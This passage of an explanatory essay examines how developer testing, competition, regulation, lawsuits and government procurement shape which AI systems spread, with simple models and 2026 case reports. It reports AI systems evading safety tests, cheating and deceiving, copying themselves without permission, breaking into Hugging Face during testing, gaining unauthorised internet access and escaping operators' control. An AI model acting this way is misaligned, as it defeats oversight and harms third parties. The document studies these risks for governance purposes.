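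Antibiotics also differ from safety tests because they kill vulnerable bacteria whether or not the bacteria are doing any harm, while an AI system can survive a test by behaving well. Tests therefore favour both honest systems and systems that evade the test. The result depends partly on whether complying is easier than pretending to comply, as in Lo and Zhao's model of penalties. It also depends on which kind of system training produces when a developer retrains a failing one until it passes.

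Müller and colleagues add that AI systems have already copied themselves without permission in experiments, which they think opens a route to uncontrolled selection. Rana and Singh (2026), in *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds*, respond that regulators can't use the distinction between breeders and ecosystems until somebody makes it measurable. They propose checking an AI agent and the software around it for five properties:

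- It can create new instances of itself.
- Changes to its prompts, memory, tools or code persist and pass to later versions.
- Something produces variation, such as fine-tuning or self-modification.
- Something selects among the variants, such as test scores, engagement or income.
- It can act on the outside world, for example through a web browser or cloud computing.

A system can have several of these properties while people still control what gets copied. Boudry counts the self-modifying Darwin Gödel Machine as domesticated because people chose its tests, while the April paper treats it as a step towards an ecosystem. Both descriptions fit, and the practical question is how easily its operators could stop it.

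### What OpenAI did when a model failed

On 28 September 2026 Reuters reported that OpenAI had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, a model it had planned to release in October. Saachi Jain, the company's safety chief, said the model had fallen short of OpenAI's standards in alignment tests. According to The Wall Street Journal, the problems included more deception and difficulty staying within authorised tasks. In November OpenAI instead released GPT-6.2 Astra, which had the lowest cheating rate in Gray Swan's ranking.

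As the domestication argument predicts, OpenAI noticed a trait, rejected the model that had it and soon offered customers another. The low cheating rate doesn't prove that OpenAI removed the trait, because Gray Swan's tests might have missed a different form of deception. But the case shows that a leading developer will sometimes give up a release in a competitive market.

Boudry claims that AI companies invariably respond to deceptive behaviour by retraining their models and selecting against it. The record is more mixed, since OpenAI released GPT-5.6 Sol, in which METR detected a lot of cheating.

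A decision about release also comes too late to prevent harm during development. The agents that attacked Hugging Face in July did so during a test. OpenAI paused training and evaluation of its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October, after a research model gained limited access to the internet. In *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November, the company said it now requires a review before staff can use a research model and another before the model is released. It also said its stricter requirements were slowing releases.

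### Promises that depend on rivals

Developers have also loosened their commitments and cited competitors as the reason. In April 2025 OpenAI revised its safety framework to say that it might adjust its requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It promised to announce any such change and to keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's.

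In February 2026 Anthropic dropped its promise not to train more capable models unless it could show in advance that its safety measures were adequate. Jared Kaplan, its chief science officer, told Time magazine that it made little sense to make such commitments alone while competitors raced ahead. The company still promised to match or exceed its competitors' safety efforts.

This supports Hendrycks's account of competition better than any evidence from customers' choices. A developer that promises only to match its rivals hasn't committed to any minimum level of care. If three developers each promise only to be as careful as the other two, they can all keep their promises while taking no care at all.

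But changes in written policy don't reliably predict what a company will do. Anthropic paused its higher-risk training after it had dropped the promise. The pauses at both companies were short and followed embarrassing incidents. They show that developers can tolerate a delay of weeks, but not that they would give up a profitable trait for years.

Some insiders thought the companies were doing too little. Jacob Coxon, a researcher at Anthropic, resigned in September 2026. According to the Center for AI Safety's newsletter, he warned that AI could cause human extinction and said that neither Anthropic nor OpenAI was acting responsibly. Digital Market Reports recounted that David Robinson, who had led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports, had left OpenAI by early October and called its culture "broken". OpenAI replied that it was strengthening its controls and that it slowed down when necessary.

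The two resignations show that people close to the decisions doubted that the companies would resist competitive pressure. People who resign in protest are not a representative sample of staff, so we can't tell from two cases how common this view is.

Resignations can also change who does the selecting. Suppose ten reviewers vote on a release and it fails because they split five to five. If two opponents resign and nobody replaces them, it passes five to three. On 8 October the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio urged people who put safety first to leave the leading AI companies. If many followed his advice, the remaining reviewers might approve more models, unless the departures slowed development or drew enough public pressure to make the companies stricter.

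### Does competition itself improve alignment?

Will Rinehart of the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, argues that competition helps alignment. In *AI Has Been A Race to the Bottom, Towards Alignment*, Rinehart (2026) responds to an audience member at a talk who worried that rivalry would make companies skimp on testing. He argues that the pressure to release new models has also created strong incentives to build better alignment tools. Boudry cites him as evidence that domestication is working, and adds that models have become more aligned over time and score better on alignment tests.

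Competition could plausibly lead companies to invest in tools for finding and fixing faults. A company that finds and fixes them quickly loses less time to its rivals, and business customers want reliable agents.

A company in a hurry wants a test that gives a quick verdict. It has a commercial reason to want an accurate test only if the faults the test misses will cost it money. Rising test scores are therefore weak evidence, on their own, that developers are keeping harmful traits out. In Eicher's simulation, selecting on an uninformative test made harmful beliefs harder to detect without making them rarer.

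Competitors also have not all improved together. In Gray Swan's ranking, some models cheated far more often than others sold in the same market. GPT-6.1 Astra was also a setback in one company's line of models. Competition may reward developers for learning to align their models, but some successful companies still sell models that cheat often.

### When developers' selection works

Developers will keep out a trait only if they want to. They may agree with customers that agents should work for longer without approval, and then nobody is selecting against autonomy. Developers' power to keep traits out matters most for traits such as deception, which can win customers but which developers would prefer to avoid.

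Developers can select against a trait only if they can detect it. Frequent behaviour that tests can reproduce, such as deleting files without permission, is easier to detect than rare behaviour or anything that a model does only when unwatched.

To keep out a trait, a developer must also be able to accept the delays caused by rejecting models that have it. Suppose a company completes a new model every two months and releases each one that passes its tests. If all pass, the newest model on sale is one month old on average. If each has an even chance of failing, independently of the others, the average age is three months. The company is about two months behind where it would have been, but it doesn't fall further behind each year, because every new model includes its latest research. If nine models in ten fail, the average age rises to 19 months, and few companies could accept that.

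How much a developer gives up by setting high standards therefore depends on how common well-behaved models are. Better training methods make strict standards easier to keep, which gives some support to Rinehart's argument about alignment tools. Even a two-month delay can be expensive in a market where Anthropic's revenue more than doubled in one quarter in the spring of 2026. A company that loses customers during a delay may also have less to spend on its next model.

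Finally, rivals and downstream users must not restore the trait. If a rival sells a model that has it, the developer has kept the trait out of its own products but not out of the market.

Downstream users can also put the trait back into the developer's own model. Suppose that each month they do this to 1 per cent of the well-behaved copies, and that the modified copies leave 20 per cent fewer successors than the others. The modified share then settles at 0.01 divided by 0.20, or 5 per cent. Biologists call this a mutation-selection balance. If the modified copies leave only 2 per cent fewer successors, their share settles at 50 per cent. If they have no disadvantage, they eventually replace the rest.

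Rana and Singh recommend that developers of high-impact agents keep records of each variant's descent and make the variants revocable. A company that runs its model on its own computers can cut off customers who misuse it, but once it publishes the weights, it can't withdraw the copies on other people's machines.

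## Can laws and agreements change which AI systems survive?

A law can apply to companies that would rather keep a profitable trait, whether they train their own models or modify someone else's. It changes which AI systems spread only if it changes how much the trait is worth to the people who choose the systems. That depends on how often the authorities detect the trait, how heavily they penalise it and how much of the market the law covers.

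Suppose a trait adds $g$ to a company's yearly profit, the authorities detect it with probability $d$ each year, and the penalty is $F$. The trait stops paying when

$$dF > g.$$

Suppose a company saves $2 million a year by skipping human checks that the law requires. If inspectors notice 5 per cent of the time and the fine is $20 million, the expected penalty is $1 million, so the company makes more money by breaking the law. If the detection rate rises to 15 per cent, the expected penalty is $3 million and complying becomes the cheaper option.

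Average losses can be misleading here, as they were for the two bettors who staked everything each round. A company with a 1 per cent chance each year of losing 90 per cent of its capital loses 0.9 per cent a year on average, but its long-run growth slows as much as if it lost 2.3 per cent every year. In the long run, rare and ruinous penalties therefore remove a trait faster than frequent small ones with the same average. In the short run they may do little. If inspectors catch 5 per cent of offenders each year, about 60 per cent will go ten years without a fine, and rivals may copy them because they look successful. But companies can also read a law and change before anyone goes bankrupt. Alchian would have called this adaptation.

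Coverage matters because companies outside the rule can grow faster than those it covers. Suppose a rule covers half of an industry. The covered companies give up the trait and grow by 10 per cent a year, while the others keep it and grow by 15 per cent. After 20 years, the companies outside the rule have 71 per cent of the business. A government can reduce this shift by regulating everything sold in its territory, so that foreign companies with the trait lose customers there too.

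### Developers in a race

The computer scientist The Anh Han and colleagues study such rules with evolutionary game theory, in which players copy whoever does better and occasionally try another strategy. In *To Regulate or Not* (2020), developers race for a prize. Unsafe developers skip precautions and work $s$ times as fast as safe ones, but a disaster wipes out their gains with probability $p$. The model counts gains per unit of time, so finishing sooner makes the prize worth more.

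The table shows a short race between two developers, with $s = 1.5$ and a prize worth 100 to a safe developer who wins it alone.

| Chance of disaster | Each developer if both are safe | Unsafe developer against a safe one | Safe developer against an unsafe one | Each developer if both are unsafe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 50 | 120 | 0 | 60 |
| 50% | 50 | 75 | 0 | 37.5 |
| 80% | 50 | 30 | 0 | 15 |

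If a developer is equally likely to face a safe or an unsafe rival, being safe earns 25 on average and being unsafe earns $112.5(1-p)$, where $p$ is the chance of disaster. Without regulation, safe developers therefore prevail only if $p$ is above $1 - 1/(3s)$, which is 78 per cent here. But two safe developers do better than two unsafe ones whenever $p$ is above $1 - 1/s$, or 33 per cent. When $p$ is between 33 and 78 per cent, competition favours unsafe behaviour even though both developers would be better off if both were safe.

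A penalty for being unsafe can let safe developers prevail. If the chance of disaster is 50 per cent, an unsafe developer earns 56.25 on average, so safe developers prevail once the expected penalty exceeds 31.25. If it exceeds 37.5, being safe is the better choice whatever the rival does.

In this model, regulation leaves developers worse off when the risk is low. With a 20 per cent chance of disaster, a penalty heavy enough to make both developers act safely would leave them with 50 each instead of 60, so Han and colleagues warn against over-regulation. However, the calculation includes only the developers' gains and losses. If disasters also hurt outsiders, the rule could be worth having at much lower risk. Regulators also have to guess the risk, and the model favours regulation at 50 per cent but not at 20.

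Later models add users and regulators. In *Do LLMs trust AI regulation?* (2025), users decide whether to trust an AI system, developers decide whether to pay the extra cost of making it safe, and regulators decide whether to enforce the rules. A user gains $b_U$ from a safe system and $\epsilon b_U$ from an unsafe one, where $\epsilon$ is negative if the unsafe system harms the user. If $\epsilon$ is −0.5, users gain on average by trusting developers if more than a third of developers build safe systems. If even an unsafe system is of some use, $\epsilon$ is positive and users gain by trusting developers even when none build safe systems, so users' choices put no pressure on developers.

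*Media and responsible AI governance* (2025) describes an earlier result in which regulation was effective and development was safe only when users based their trust on how effective regulators were. Enforcement costs money, and a regulator has less reason to pay for it if people will use AI systems regardless. The 2025 model adds commentators, who can investigate developers, acting as informal regulators. Gray Swan's public ranking of cheating rates might have a similar effect.

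*Trust or Check?* (2026) models repeated dealings between users and developers. Users choose among five strategies, which differ in when to adopt a system and how often to check its output. In the model, stronger punishment makes safe development more attractive in the long run, while weak enforcement lets unsafe developers persist or even dominate. Regulators aren't players in the model, so it doesn't show whether they would keep enforcing the rules.

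### What the EU's AI Act covers

The European Union's AI Act is a comprehensive law, but much of it does not apply yet. It bans some uses of AI and sets stricter requirements for uses it classifies as high-risk. The European Commission's *AI Act* page lists nine banned practices, including harmful manipulation and deception. The high-risk uses include sorting job applications, scoring exams and deciding who gets a loan.

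Fines for practices banned under the EU AI Act can reach €35 million or 7 per cent of a company's worldwide annual turnover (Mills, 2026, *EU AI Act High-Risk Deadline Extended to 2027*). If the authorities caught a fifth of offenders each year and always imposed the 7 per cent fine, the expected penalty would be 1.4 per cent of turnover. Few traits would be worth that much to a company. The Act's coverage is weaker than its penalties. It bans manipulation only when the manipulation causes or is likely to cause significant harm, so a chatbot that flatters people to keep them coming back would often be legal.

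The high-risk rules matter more for autonomy because they require systems to allow effective human oversight. A company that dropped this oversight to save money would break the law. But these rules apply only to certain uses, and ordinary software engineering, where companies use agents most, isn't one of them.

The EU's rules for high-risk AI don't apply yet. In May 2026 the EU adopted an amendment, the Digital Omnibus on AI, that moved the date for most high-risk uses from August 2026 to December 2027. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing updated in October 2026, gives August 2028 as the date for AI built into regulated products. The EU delayed the rules partly because the technical standards were late. Europe's standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025, and had published only one of the standards by October 2026. Without a standard, companies have no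 simple way to show that they comply, and regulators have a harder time proving violations.

Separate EU rules for general-purpose models, such as those behind chatbots, have applied since August 2025, and enforcement began a year later. The rules require developers of the most capable models to assess and reduce large-scale risks. A voluntary code of practice for these developers lists loss of control among those risks, so it is the part of the EU's system that comes closest to addressing AI that evades oversight. Following the code doesn't give a developer the legal presumption of compliance that following an official standard would.

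Regulation can also select among companies. Mills reports a Commission estimate that compliance will cost between €23,850 and €40,400 for certain high-risk systems. The higher figure is 4 per cent of revenue for a company with sales of €1 million, but negligible for one with sales of €1 billion. Large companies could therefore gain market share, which would make the other traits of their systems more common too. The amendment reduces this effect by simplifying the obligations of smaller organisations, as ALFIE's *EU AI Act implementation* notes.

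### Voluntary deadlines and a lawsuit in the United States

On 29 September 2026 six American companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence ("super intelligence" is the Trump administration's term for AI in general). Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026), in *AISN #83*, list them as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and xAI, which belongs to SpaceX. The accord contained no dates. The companies agreed to some at a meeting on 3 December, according to the Reuters report in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*:

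- By 31 December 2026, each company will form an internal safety team, hire an external auditor and announce how it will introduce technical controls.
- By 31 January 2027, it will have minimum internal standards for those controls, and will aim to have an independent board committee review its compliance.

The controls are meant to stop models from accessing computer systems in unexpected ways, as they did in the 2026 break-ins. But the pledges are voluntary and the auditors have no deadline (Stan 2026, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*). In the penalty condition, the accord could raise $d$ but sets no $F$. It also covers only six companies, all American.

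Breaking a voluntary promise can still lead to a penalty. California sued OpenAI on 16 November over the attack on Hugging Face (ABC News, *California sues OpenAI, alleging AI development lacked adequate safeguards*, 2026). The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI put growth ahead of safety and misled the public by claiming to test its models in secure environments under constant oversight. The case rests on California's unfair competition and public nuisance laws, and no court has yet ruled on the allegations.

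California's unfair-competition law allows a penalty of up to $2,500 for each violation, so the total depends on what the court counts as a violation. According to the complaint, OpenAI has admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. The maximum penalty would be $200,000 if the court counted 80 incidents, a negligible amount for OpenAI, but $2.5 billion if it counted a million misled users. An injunction could matter more than either penalty, because it could require OpenAI to change how it tests models.

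The suit could also make OpenAI pay costs that the market left to outsiders such as Hugging Face. But lawsuits give developers a reason to promise less in public and disclose fewer incidents. The attorney general already accuses OpenAI of refusing to give details of every incident it knows about. A law that required prompt reporting and punished concealment more heavily than the incident itself would reduce this problem.

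### Agreements to slow down

In Han's model, a developer that takes precautions alone earns nothing against an unsafe rival. Developers could avoid this by agreeing to slow down together, but competition law restricts agreements between rivals. The Associated Press reported that chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI in September 2026, alleging that the companies' leaders had made an illegal agreement by publicly supporting slower AI development.

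AI companies have asked Congress and federal regulators for a broad antitrust exemption that would let them coordinate a slowdown. The Trump administration called the request "moat-digging", according to Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*. Federal Trade Commission Chair Andrew Ferguson has questioned whether companies are sincere in asking for both more safety regulation and an antitrust exemption, according to Law360's *FTC Chair Wary Of AI's Dual Push For Regs, Antitrust Shield*.

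The suspicion is reasonable, because in the earlier example of two sellers, both earned more when they both cut their output, but their customers paid 50% more per unit. A regulator who saw only that two companies had agreed to do less couldn't tell whether they were preventing a disaster or raising prices. The sellers' agreement would also be fragile, because either seller could earn even more by secretly returning to its old output. Developers who agreed to slow down would face the same temptation, and rivals outside the agreement could overtake all of them.

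Companies may not need a broad exemption. In Miller's *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate*, a competition lawyer argues that existing law leaves more room for joint safety work than the debate suggests. An agreement to share tests for break-ins, for example, would restrict output much less than an agreement to stop training, but it would also do less to remove the pressure to race. The accord offers another way to coordinate, since the government agreed the same dates with all six companies. Ferguson is a vice-chair of the task force that agreed those dates, so he isn't opposed to every form of joint commitment.

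### The government as a customer

Governments also select AI systems by buying them, and they may want traits that a developer is trying to keep out. The US defence department signed a $200 million contract with Anthropic in July 2025. According to Press Rundown's *U.S. appeals court upholds Pentagon’s supply chain risk designation of Anthropic* (2026), the department later wanted to use Anthropic's Claude models for all lawful purposes. Anthropic wanted assurances that the department wouldn't use them for fully autonomous weapons or domestic mass surveillance. When negotiations failed, the department designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk, which also restricts defence contractors' use of Claude in their work for the military.

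Courts have disagreed about the Pentagon's designation of Anthropic as a supply chain risk. In August 2026 a federal judge in California called one designation "unlawful retaliation" (Kelley, 2026, *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was ‘illegal and baseless’*), but her ruling left the Pentagon free to stop buying Claude (Popular AI, 2026, *The Pentagon can stop buying Claude*). In September an appeals court in Washington voted two to one to uphold a second designation, made under a different law. The majority held that Claude's built-in restrictions and the contract dispute could make it unreliable in military operations (ABC News, 2026, *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk*). The dissenting judge objected that openly enforcing restrictions isn't the kind of risk the law covers. Morse (2026, *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive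 Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*) expects the full court to rehear the case.

The department was selecting models by how often they refuse requests, which can be measured. In June, Tech Times' *The Pentagon Is Racing to Replace Anthropic's Claude* (2026) reported that the department was testing models from OpenAI, Google and xAI as replacements for Claude. *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No* (Biddle, 2026) describes documents showing that the military wanted a tool from OpenAI with "minimal refusal rates". Users could control such a tool more easily, but it would remove a check that the developer might otherwise provide.

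The contract was too small to decide Anthropic's future, since the company took in about 85 times as much in the third quarter of 2026. The restriction on contractors could affect more of its business, because a contractor that can't use Claude for military work may find it simpler to use another model for everything. If developers instead build separate military models, low refusal rates could become standard in those models while civilian models change little.

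### What happened when drugs needed approval

Governments have sometimes made safety a condition of selling a product. In 1937 an American company sold an antibacterial drug dissolved in a poisonous liquid, and more than 100 people died. The law didn't require safety tests, and the authorities could prosecute the company only for mislabelling. A law passed the next year barred companies from selling a new drug until they had shown it was safe, however much customers wanted it.

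From 1938, the law required companies to show that new drugs were safe, but not that they worked. Congress added that requirement in 1962, and the Food and Drug Administration began reviewing the drugs it had approved since 1938. By 1984 the review had covered 3,443 products and found 1,051 of them, nearly a third, ineffective. These drugs had survived on the market because approval screened only for safety, and patients and doctors often can't tell whether a drug caused a recovery.

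This would be harder with AI. An illegal drug needs a factory and shipments that customs officers can seize, whereas anyone can send an open-weight model abroad as a file. An approved drug keeps the same ingredients for years, but a developer may replace its model every few months. If a review took six months and a developer finished a new model every two, three newer models would be ready by the time the regulator approved the first. A model can also do harm before its release, so a regulator would have to set conditions for training and testing as well as for sales.

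A law could still make a trait rare without reaching every copy. Companies that use AI agents have offices, bank accounts and customers, so they have more to lose by breaking it than an anonymous hobbyist does. In the earlier example of users who put an unwanted trait back into a developer's model, a law that raised the modified copies' disadvantage from 2 to 20 per cent would cut their eventual share from 50 per cent to 5. That would be a great improvement for a trait such as flattery, but it wouldn't be enough for a trait that could cause a catastrophe even if only one copy had it.

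### Rules for systems that change

Drug regulators approve a fixed product, but an AI agent can pass altered prompts, memories and tools to its successors. Rana and Singh argue that current rules and standards do not identify when a system starts to evolve in this way. They want regulators to ask "Can this system become a lineage?" in addition to assessing how capable it is.

They propose keeping records of each variant's descent and setting conditions for releasing powerful agents. An agent could not acquire cloud computing by itself or deploy itself without supervision. It would have to run in an isolated environment, with independent records of its riskier actions. It would also have to pass shutdown tests in conditions that differ from its training.

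Most of these conditions concern actions that an inspector can observe. Finding out whether an agent rented a server without permission is easier than finding out whether it has a desire to survive. This raises $d$, at least for companies that keep honest records. The conditions would do little to stop someone from downloading an open-weight model and ignoring them.

Rana and Singh call for measurable thresholds, but most of theirs are prohibitions without numbers. Regulators could adapt a measure from epidemiology, the average number of new infections that each infection causes. For agents, the equivalent would be the average number of new copies that each copy starts without a person's approval. If that number is 0.5, one copy leads to an expected total of two copies, including itself. At 0.9, the expected total is ten, and at 1 or above, it has no limit. A regulator could require developers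 to keep the number well below 1 in tests, since a change in the agent's surroundings could raise it.

### Regulators have competitors too

Governments want AI companies to invest in their countries, and armies don't want to fall behind their rivals. Competition may therefore weaken laws just as it weakens companies' promises. The EU's delay gives this objection some support. In *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, Raposo (2026) notes that people described the amendment as cutting burdens and "protecting Europe's competitiveness". She considers the changes more cosmetic than real, and thinks the Act still demands too much. But late standards also contributed to the delay, and the amendment that postponed some rules also added a ban on AI tools that create non-consensual sexual images.

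Selection among countries is also much weaker than selection among companies. A country with a strict AI law might lose some investment, but it doesn't go bankrupt and disappear. Competition affects its laws mainly through the losses politicians expect, and those expectations can be wrong. The United States has kept its drug approval system since 1938, even though pharmaceutical companies could have moved their business elsewhere.

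A large market can spread strict rules beyond its borders. A foreign developer will follow the EU's rules if its profits there exceed the cost of complying. It will follow them everywhere if a separate, less strict version for other countries would cost more than it saves. The legal scholar Anu Bradford calls this the Brussels effect. For AI, the effect should be stronger for rules that require a different model than for rules that require a different setting. Training a second model might cost millions of dollars, while a developer can switch an approval step on for European customers and off for everyone else. Rules about autonomy are therefore among the least likely to spread this way.

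A government also can't restrain a rival's army by controlling access to its market, because the army doesn't need to sell its weapons there. To restrain military AI, countries would need agreements that let each check what the others are doing, but copies of a program are harder for an inspector to count than missiles.
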